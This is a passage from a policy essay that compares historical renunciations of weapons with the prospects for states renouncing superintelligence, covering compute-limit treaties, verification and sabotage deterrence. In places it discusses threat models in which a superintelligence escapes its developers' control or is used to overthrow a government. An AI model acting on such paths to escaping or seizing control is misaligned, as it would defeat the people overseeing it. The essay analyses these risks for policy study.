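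India and Pakistan later became counterexamples to Solingen's theory. In May 1998, seven years into its economic opening, India tested nuclear weapons under a Hindu nationalist government that continued the opening. Pakistan responded with its own tests within weeks, on the orders of Nawaz Sharif, who was prime minister again. Libya doesn't fit neatly either. Gaddafi sided with his economic reformers in 1998 but ordered a plant with ten thousand centrifuges about three years later. Solingen replies that outward-looking leaders can miscalculate and play to nationalism. This explains Sharif's decision but makes the theory less useful for predicting what similar leaders will do.

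Solingen applied the theory only to second-tier states that made their choices in an integrated world economy, and excluded the first five nuclear powers, which limits its use in comparisons with great powers. China already looked like an exception in 1994, because it wanted foreign trade while resisting other international rules. A country has less to fear from its customers and lenders if they cannot easily do without it.

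### The profitable half survived

None of the four countries had to close a profitable industry. The commercial cost (C) was close to zero in every case, and histories of these decisions rarely mention it because nobody had to argue about it.

The treaties limit what states lose by renouncing weapons, because they allow peaceful uses of the same materials and technology. Article IV of the NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so members can build power stations, enrich uranium for fuel and sell reactors abroad. The BWC bans germs only in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a vaccine maker can still grow anthrax. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets factories use many of the ingredients of poison gas, under inspection.

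Sweden still gets roughly 30% of its electricity from nuclear power. South Africa kept Koeberg and Safari-1, which became one of the world's main sources of medical isotopes. The United States converted its germ laboratories at Fort Detrick to cancer research. The Nixon Library's *Chemical Biological Warfare* (2023), a guide to its records, lists files on Nixon's trip there in October 1971 to announce the change. American scientists first moved genes between organisms in the early 1970s, and the biotechnology industry that followed developed entirely under the ban on germ weapons.

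This arrangement made the bans affordable, but it also made them easier to get around. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts the spread of nuclear power while weapons proliferation slowed as a success, but thinks that Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology from 1953, probably sped up proliferation. South Africa got its Safari-1 research reactor through the program. Sagan's review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, finds that researchers still lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power affects the pursuit of weapons.

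### Promising technologies that people dropped

Civilian uses of nuclear technology generally survived renunciation, and peaceful nuclear explosions are the clearest exception. In the 1960s American engineers proposed using them to dig harbors and canals and to release natural gas from rock. Article V of the NPT promised that all members would share the benefits. South Africa's bomb program grew out of research on such explosions.

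Project Plowshare, the United States program for peaceful nuclear explosions, carried out 27 tests and ended in 1977 without a single commercial use. The gas that the explosions released was slightly radioactive, and no company wanted to sell it to households. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful nuclear explosions by 1988, using some to put out burning gas wells and others to make underground storage caverns. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. By then states had little left to give up, because drilling and ordinary explosives could do nearly all the same work without fallout.

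*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects many more cases of technologies that people delayed or never built. It includes weapons with no commercial use, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Other technologies in the collection promised civilian benefits or led toward technologies that had them. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of what people lost.

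| Technology | What it promised | What people probably lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Flights lasting days | Little, since tankers could refuel ordinary aircraft in the air |
| Project Westford, a belt of copper needles in orbit | Radio links that an enemy could not cut | Little, since communications satellites did the job better |
| French hovertrains | Very fast travel without wheels | Some speed, though high-speed trains on rails gave most of it |
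| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | Better economic planning and an early internet | Possibly a lot, but nobody knows whether it would have worked |
| Electric cars in the early 1900s | Quiet, clean driving | A lot in hindsight, though batteries of the time limited their range |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative | "Machines that think" | Some years of AI research, on computers too weak for the goal |

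Few of these losses resulted from concern about danger. A committee stopped the Soviet network, conflicts of interest among French officials ended the hovertrain, and the electric car failed partly because buyers thought gasoline engines more masculine. Maas uses the collection to argue that observers underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. That is a fair point about how often people stop, but the collection contains hardly any case in which a government knowingly gave up a large and growing income because the technology was too dangerous.

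AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people passed up despite a strong economic incentive. Its candidates include geoengineering, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and nuclear power. Nuclear power is the strongest example of the three. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010. The plants worked and made money, but Germany closed the last of them in April 2023, largely because voters feared accidents.

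Germany could give up nuclear power because it had coal, gas, wind, solar power and imports to fall back on, and because it spread the plant closures over two decades. A technology's commercial value, like a weapon's military utility, is what it adds beyond the best substitute. Governments seem willing to give up even a profitable technology when customers can get most of the same benefit from a substitute.

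### What AI already earns

An unfinished nuclear weapon brings in no revenue, and engineers in Sweden, South Africa and Libya spent money for years before they could have produced anything to show their governments or sell. Maas lists "no intermediate profitable use cases" among the features that made past restraint easier, and finds that AI lacks this feature. Developers sell each AI model while they work on the next, so every step toward a more dangerous system can pay for itself.

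The sums involved in AI are also much larger than those in the four cases. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI, and early in 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year. AI also brings in revenue, while none of the weapons in the four cases had any sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion the year before. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026.

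These companies' investors, suppliers and customers include many of the groups that oppose the bomb in Solingen's theory: exporters, banks and skilled professionals. Their interest in open markets gave them a reason to support nuclear restraint, but it now gives them a reason to support building AI, because many of them own shares in the companies or use the technology at work.

### Could a ban on superintelligence spare the income?

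A ban might cover only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and leave less capable AI legal. This would copy the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most members from building nuclear weapons but lets them run civilian reactors.

There is a good case that such a ban would leave most of today's income intact, because all of it comes from systems that are not superintelligent. Customers pay for help with writing software, answering questions and handling documents, and they would still pay for it under a ban. Most companies have barely begun to reorganize their work around the models they can already buy. Developers could spend years making those models cheaper, faster and more reliable, and sales could keep growing without any rise in the maximum level of ability.

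The case against starts with the revenue that investors need. Suppose equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return. Spending $650 billion then has to bring in about $195 billion a year: $130 billion to replace the equipment and $65 billion in profit. That is roughly four times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic given above. The comparison is crude, because the four big companies also use their data centers for advertising and ordinary cloud services. But it suggests that much of the money is a bet on future growth, and some of that growth depends on abilities that a ban might forbid.

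The limit would also be harder to set than the nuclear one. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, and that wide gap lets a government permit one and forbid the other. There is no such gap between a commercial system that is very good at AI research and a system that can improve itself. The most valuable products would probably be the ones closest to the limit, and developers would always have an incentive to argue for moving it.

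Both answers can be right, because they concern different people's income. A hospital or a software firm that uses AI would lose little for several years, and might even gain as rivals caught up with the leading models and prices fell. The leading developers would lose much more, since they charge extra for being ahead and have raised money on the promise of staying there. A ban could cost the economy little at first but still ruin some of its most valuable companies. The longer it lasted, the more everyone else would also lose in medicines, materials and growth that only more capable systems could have delivered. Nobody can estimate that loss with any confidence, but Nixon, Erlander, de Klerk and Gaddafi did not have to weigh a comparable one when they renounced weapons programs.

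## How the explanations compare across the cases

The cost of the weapon seldom mattered much in the four decisions. The table shows how much economic cost and six other explanations mattered in each case. "Decisive" means the government would probably have kept the weapon, or the option of building it, without this cause. "Contributing" means good evidence links the cause to the decision, its timing or its extent. "Absent" means such evidence is missing or points the other way. A case can have two decisive causes. Economic cost includes penalties only if giving up the weapon would have ended them.

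| Explanation | Sweden (nuclear) | United States (biological) | South Africa (nuclear) | Libya (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military utility | Contributing: the Supreme Commander left the bomb out of his 1965 defense plan | Decisive: germs could take two weeks to make anyone ill | Contributing: the foreign ministry wrote in 1988 that the bomb had stopped neither ANC attacks nor sanctions | Contributing: after thirty years the program had no enriched uranium |
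| A substitute for the weapon | Contributing: officers believed that American nuclear weapons protected Sweden | Decisive: nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack | Absent: no ally or other weapon took the bomb's place | Absent: Washington never guaranteed Gaddafi's survival in writing |
| Normative pressure | Contributing: the Social Democratic women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956 | Contributing: more than 5,000 scientists signed a petition against germ warfare | Contributing: de Klerk said he had disliked the bomb since he first learned of it | Absent: Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and then cheated |
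| Status | Absent: Sweden became widely known for disarmament only after the option had lapsed | Contributing: Nixon called the public relations aspect "very important" | Contributing: de Klerk wanted as much international credibility as possible from joining the NPT | Contributing: Gaddafi told Blair he did not want to look as if he had given in |
| Domestic politics | Decisive: Erlander's party postponed the decision in 1956 to avoid a split | Contributing: Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism to grow | Decisive: de Klerk told colleagues within weeks of taking office that the bombs would go | Contributing: Gaddafi sided with his economic reformers in 1998 |
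| Coercion with assurance | Absent: Washington disapproved but threatened no penalty | Absent: Nixon faced no threat and asked for nothing in return | Absent: Washington's five conditions for lifting sanctions all concerned political reform | Decisive: the announcement came the day after Blair promised a positive response |
| Economic cost | Contributing: no institution wanted to pay for a reprocessing plant | Absent: agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year | Absent: the program cost a small fraction of what sanctions over apartheid did | Contributing: under sanctions, oil output fell to half its 1970s peak |

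Several of these marks are debatable. Swedish campaigners had moral reasons and Erlander had political ones, so a historian could fairly call normative pressure decisive in Sweden as well. Pauly might mark coercion as contributing in South Africa, because the end of apartheid made foreign acceptance possible. The mark for low utility in Libya is the least certain, because Gaddafi seems to have valued his program, at least until he learned that the CIA had been listening to his supplier.

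### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if no state renounces a weapon without it, and sufficient if every state that meets it renounces the weapon. The four cases can test only whether a condition is necessary, because testing whether it is sufficient requires states that met the condition but kept their weapons.

Low military utility and domestic politics appear in all four cases. Finding domestic politics in every case means little, because the label covers any party, faction or official with a stake in the outcome, and nearly every government decision involves some of them. Low utility is more informative, but Taiwan and South Korea cast doubt on it. A bomb might have helped either of them against a dangerous neighbor, and they stopped because the United States could withdraw something they needed more than a bomb. One could answer that American protection reduced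 what a bomb would add to their defenses. That fits the definition of military utility, but it makes low utility almost the same condition as having a substitute for the bomb.

A looser version of the explanation does hold, because the leaders in all four cases came to think they would be at least as safe without the weapon. Erlander said so in 1961. Gaddafi seems to have reached that view only in December 2003, and he was still nervous about it. This version adds little to the claim that leaders try not to endanger themselves.

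The Soviet germ program shows that a weapon's low military utility is not enough to make a state renounce it. Most senior Soviet officers thought little of germ weapons, and the country had thousands of nuclear weapons as a substitute, but the program grew anyway. The main difference from the United States was political, since nobody made General Smirnov defend the Soviet program as the Joint Chiefs had to defend theirs in Kissinger's review. Both superpowers also kept chemical weapons for decades without valuing them much.

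North Korea has faced heavy sanctions, isolation and almost universal disapproval over its nuclear weapons. But its leaders believe, or at least have said for years, that they need the weapons to deter an American attack, and they cite Libya as a reason not to trust assurances. Pressure has not been enough to make leaders give up nuclear weapons when they think their survival depends on them.

### How the causes combine

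A weapon of little use is easy to give up, because the officers who would normally defend it have little to lose. But someone with power still needs a reason to end the program. Whether they gain from ending it usually depends on party politics or reputation, which also affect how far the renunciation goes.

Nixon's toxin decision is the best evidence on what determines how much a state gives up, because he considered several weapons at once, with almost the same advisers and public mood for each. He kept unpopular weapons that the Pentagon wanted, such as nerve gas, but gave up toxins, which had a weak military case and would have been awkward to defend in public. Concern for reputation therefore widened the ban, but only to weapons the armed forces could easily spare.

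South Africa offers the best evidence on the timing of renunciation. By the end of 1988 the foreign ministry doubted the bomb's usefulness and the war in Angola was ending, yet the program continued until de Klerk replaced P. W. Botha in September 1989. The bomb's military value had hardly changed that year. The comparison between the two leaders is imperfect, because de Klerk also planned to end white rule, which gave him a reason to hurry that Botha never had.

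Libya fits this account less well. Gaddafi had wanted a deal for years, but by late 2003 he could expect less from the program and trusted the other side more.

### Wider histories of arms control

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* looks at a much longer list of weapons, reviewing past bans and limits to judge the prospects for military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers the same subject. Both works separate whether states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems, from whether they can make one work. That depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it and check on each other, and on how many of them have to take part.

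CNAS ranks military value above every other factor. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet states have banned gas and kept nuclear arsenals. Gas has low military value but is not useless, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder for them to see, breathe and aim.

The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately reached similar conclusions. Watts's criteria, as CNAS summarizes them, include how effective a weapon is, how widely armies have deployed it, and whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) merges their findings into twelve factors, by which a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, if something else can do a similar job, and if no state has yet built it into its forces. Blinding lasers met most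 of the conditions. Armies gave up little because they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. The resulting treaty bans the use of lasers designed to blind but still allows soldiers to kill with a laser.

These histories support the first two rows of the table and add a condition it leaves out. None of the four states had made the weapon a working part of its armed forces. Sweden and Libya never had the weapon, South Africa never went beyond the first phase of its strategy, and the United States had no settled policy on when to use biological weapons.

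The wider histories fit the four cases less well in other respects. Their criteria imply that nuclear weapons should be among the hardest to give up, but three of the four cases are nuclear. This is probably because a weapon's value depends on who holds it. South Africa's six bombs, which it could not use without inviting massive retaliation, were worth much less to it than the American arsenal was to the United States.

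The cases also differ in how well reciprocity explains them. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states keep to limits mainly because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." Yet none of the four states waited for a rival to give up the same weapon. Morrow studied how armies behave while fighting each other, when the enemy's next move matters most. The four governments were deciding which weapons to own, and none was in a war in which it needed the one it gave up. The reciprocity argument is a much better fit for the superpowers' chemical arsenals, which each side kept because the other had one.

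Leaders and parties hardly appear in any of these lists. That is reasonable for studies of which weapons states agree to ban, but without those factors the lists cannot explain why South Africa disarmed in 1989 rather than 1985.

### Whether renunciation lasts

In 2022 CNAS counted the ban on antipersonnel landmines as largely successful. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which had 166 members, forbids them to use, make, store or transfer mines that go off when a person triggers them. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland notified the United Nations that they were leaving. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December, Finland's on 10 January 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ban lifted*, 2026), and Poland's on 20 February.

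Four of the five governments had given their reasons that March in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025). The ministers wrote that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland also cited growing threats.

The war in Ukraine had also changed the military argument. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes the Russian defensive line of 2023, which ran for more than 800 kilometers and combined trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. The line slowed the Ukrainian counteroffensive and played a large part in stopping it. Landmines, which had seemed like a weapon a European army could do without, now looked useful again to countries that might have to hold off a Russian advance.

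The treaty's withdrawal rules gave the most threatened members a reason to leave before a war began. A member can normally leave six months after giving notice, but to preserve the ban in wartime, the treaty binds a member at war until the war ends. Ukraine, which was using mines, tried to get around this in July 2025 by declaring that it had suspended the treaty, but the other members rejected the move in December. As Delval and Rogers point out, Russia's other neighbors left while they still lawfully could.

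Leaving the anti-personnel mine treaty did not always mean rearming. Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, which amounts to hedging (Euronews, 2025). Finland has gone further and is moving to restart production, with a million mines planned (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Lithuania and Poland also plan to make them. Poland had dismantled its whole stockpile by 2016 (Sandboxx, *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*), so even a complete and honest renunciation can be temporary.

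Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The five withdrawals cannot have contributed much to that total, because the first took effect only at the end of the year.

The law does not explain why the four main renunciations have lasted longer. A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, half of what the landmine treaty requires, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A formal treaty does not seem essential at the start, either. Nixon renounced biological weapons by presidential decision, and that decision has held for more than fifty-five years. American landmine policy also rests on executive decisions, because the United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, but that policy has changed repeatedly. The Biden administration restricted the mines in 2022 but sent some to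 Ukraine in 2024, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy in December 2025.

The difference depends partly on whether the original argument for giving up the weapon still holds. Germs still take days to make people ill, whatever Russia does, so even proof of Soviet cheating did not revive the American program. The argument against landmines was less durable, because for countries on Russia's border it depended partly on peace in Europe. Morrow's work suggests that institutions help too, because democracies are somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after an opponent has broken it.

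Some weapons programs also take much longer to rebuild than others. A country can start making simple mines fairly quickly, but Sweden would need new plants before it could make plutonium for a bomb. Libya's officials soon felt cheated, but their decision lasted, mainly because by then they had neither the equipment nor a supplier to start again.

South Africa kept its weapons uranium, so it could build a bomb sooner than Libya could, but it has no enemy that would make doing so worthwhile. Sweden's renunciation looks the most conditional of the four, because it rested partly on trust in American protection. If Sweden lost that trust, the case for going without a bomb would weaken, though it would still need years to build one.

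### What four cases can support

This comparison selected all four cases because they ended in renunciation. They can show what governments that gave up a weapon had in common, but not how often governments in the same position kept theirs. The Soviet Union and North Korea provide some contrast, though they were also hand-picked, as examples of refusal.

The table also has more explanations than cases. If each of the seven explanations can only be present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and the table contains four of them. Changing a single mark can change which explanations all the cases share. If Gaddafi's belief in his program is given more weight than its actual state, low utility becomes absent in Libya, and domestic politics is the only explanation still present in all four cases. The evidence behind the marks is also uneven. The marks for Nixon can be based on minutes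 taken at the time, while those for de Klerk depend heavily on what participants chose to remember.

The United States is the only superpower in the table, and it gave up a minor part of its arsenal. It kept its chemical weapons for another two decades and still has its nuclear weapons.

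## Which of these conditions could hold for a leading AI power

Nixon gave up a minor weapon, but superintelligence, if anyone can build it, might improve every other weapon a country has. A leading AI power, today the United States or China, would renounce superintelligence by declaring that it will not build it, even though it could. It would keep less capable AI, as Sweden kept its power reactors.

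Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a state that renounced it would be closer to Sweden in 1965 than to South Africa in 1989. Nixon could end the germ weapons program with a memorandum because the government owned the laboratories. But private companies are building the most advanced American AI, so the government would have to forbid them to go further, which would probably take an act of Congress.

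A company or state that slows down but still intends to build the system has not renounced it. The same is true of one that builds the system and promises not to destroy rivals with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls that promise "restraint" and treats never building superintelligence as a separate option.

### A weapon its owner might not control

Nixon publicly called germ weapons uncontrollable, but his officials privately had a better argument for giving them up, which was that nuclear weapons already served the same purpose. The concern about control is stronger for superintelligence than it was for germ weapons, but it is harder to argue that a state already has something that could take superintelligence's place.

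Tests had shown that American germ weapons behaved fairly predictably, but nobody can say the same of the AI systems that companies hope to develop into superintelligence. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers in a model until the model performs well, and nobody can reliably read those numbers to learn what it will do in a new situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this unpredictability as a main reason for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They also cite a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

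Some people who take the danger of AI seriously still want to build it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how developers work and that the right choices can make it very small. A president who accepted this argument would demand better safety work instead of renouncing the technology.

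The military case for building superintelligence is that the first country to have it would dominate the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued this, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI of roughly human ability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise for the sake of argument and concludes that this premise makes a race self-defeating.

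They give three reasons. First, if superintelligence would let the United States overpower nuclear-armed states, China and Russia would have good reason to stop the project, perhaps by attacking data centers and chip factories. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because rivals who could steal the research would keep pace, and those who could not would have more reason to attack. Second, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual one, but sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Third, whoever ran a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably overthrow the American government too.

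Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even weak inspections might provide enough trust.

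That result depends on valuing a solo win at 2 points. An advocate of racing would say it is worth far more. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

| Points for winning alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent |
| 6 | 20 percent |
| 9 | 50 percent |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

Above 10 points, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The dispute is therefore about how dangerous winning would be, which nobody can measure. The points are only illustrative.

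Katzke and Futerman also show how a cautious government could still decide to build. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and they consider that outcome just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will take the 10 percent risk. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, stopping would become the safer choice.

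The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), he argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb. If AI made submarines visible in the oceans, the great powers could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Nuclear weapons make North Korea very dangerous to invade despite its tiny economy, and Fearon expects they would do the same for a country that fell behind in AI.

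If Fearon is right, a state that renounced superintelligence could fall back on its nuclear weapons, as Nixon did. But nuclear weapons would replace much less of what superintelligence offers than they did of germ weapons. They could do nearly everything the United States might have wanted from germs, but they can't run a cyberattack, design a drone or discover a drug. Fearon himself thinks better AI targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

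If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not give a state decisive military power, states also have fewer reasons to renounce it. Rivals have less cause to attack and a coup looks less certain to succeed, so the race becomes a more ordinary competition, which states seldom give up. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own aims. Renunciation therefore seems most likely if leaders fear losing control of superintelligence but are not very afraid of a rival getting it first. Those beliefs are compatible, but people who think superintelligence would be powerful enough to escape control usually also think it would be powerful enough to win a war.

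### If the other side cheated

The United States kept to its renunciation of germ weapons despite Soviet cheating because the weapons were not decisive. On Fearon's view, a state might also tolerate a rival's secret superintelligence, at least as a weapon.

The accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed only people downwind of the plant, but if a secret project lost control of a superintelligence, the harm might reach every country, including those that had kept their promise not to build one. A state that gave up superintelligence because it feared losing control would therefore have to care what every other state was doing. Nixon did not have to when he renounced biological weapons.

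Stopping alone would also gain little time. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, they might gain a couple of years.

Under one proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Its main rule limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

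| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The limit would prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had shown for years that they could solve problems of control.

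Inspectors could check compliance because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few factories make. Governments would find the existing chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

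Counting chips would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today, the threshold for the ban, would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the threshold for monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and inspectors would interview them and rely on intelligence and whistleblowers. The superpowers dropped a research ban from the germ weapons treaty, and a ban on AI training research would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

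Verification looks easier for superintelligence than it was for germ weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can detect, whereas the Soviet Union could hide germ plants among vaccine factories. But satellites can't detect what the chips are calculating. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn military secrets, and a government may prefer an arms race to letting them in. Katzke and Futerman suggest separating the chips that train large models from those that run military systems.

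Katzke and Futerman base part of their optimism on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread through the economy. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian versions are often identical. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but think that superintelligence would stand out while nobody has it and no economy depends on it. That seems right if building it requires an enormous new data center, but less so if it requires only a few last improvements to a commercial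 model.

Timing is another problem. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because after that point inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models. By November 2026 Amodei was already asking for a legal speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence between governments.

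### Sabotage and promises

A state might also hold back from a bid for dominance through AI because it expected rivals to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals could tamper with the state's training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

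One advantage of sabotage over a treaty is that rivals don't have to trust each other. But Fearon thinks the military danger is too small to justify a preventive attack. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so they could attack over a threat that isn't real. He adds that a victim may be unable to prove who was behind a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate. An attack on an American or Chinese data center would also be an attack on a nuclear power, whereas Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025.

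Even if the threat worked, the result would be closer to hedging than renunciation, because the deterred country would keep its chips and researchers and wait for a better chance. Pauly's assurance dilemma also applies, since a government that expects more sabotage even after it stops its program has reason to hide or spread out its computers, which would make later inspections harder.

Patell and Guest want to lower the risk of such attacks by making rivals less afraid of an American superintelligence. They propose that the United States promise not to use it to threaten rivals' survival. They say rivals might not believe this promise, because a country with overwhelming power would lose little by breaking its word, and because its intentions could change with its leaders. The second problem is serious, since Gaddafi's bargain with Bush did little to protect him under Obama.

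Patell and Guest reply that the promise would not have to be fully convincing. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one, so a little reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on the United States keeping control of the system, because a government can't promise how a superintelligence will behave if it can't control it.

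### The Chemical Corps and the AI companies

The Army Chemical Corps, the branch most closely tied to germ weapons, had few supporters in 1969. The germ program was small, the other services did not depend on it, and the Joint Chiefs gave it up in one meeting. AI companies spend many thousands of times as much as the germ program cost, and their customers include the Pentagon. Patell and Guest mention military contracts of up to $200 million for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

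The best evidence that domestic politics could still favor limits is that some of these companies are asking for them. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators with employee-level access, a limit on self-improving AI and slower development of frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the outline as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown.

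Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

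The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered in December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the OpenAI proposal as a wish to "pace" too.

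In none of this has a state renounced anything. Anthropic intends to train the model, and its decision does not bind its competitors or the government. A company can also reverse such a decision without asking anyone. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be safe.

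Companies can make it harder for a state to build a weapon, as Sweden's power industry did when it chose reactors that were unsuited to making a bomb. But Sweden had a single state-controlled company developing its own reactors, so the government could not turn to a competitor. If Anthropic permanently stopped developing AI, the United States would still have OpenAI, Google and others.

The Trump administration has so far preferred cooperating with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president told reporters (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating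 ambition*) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

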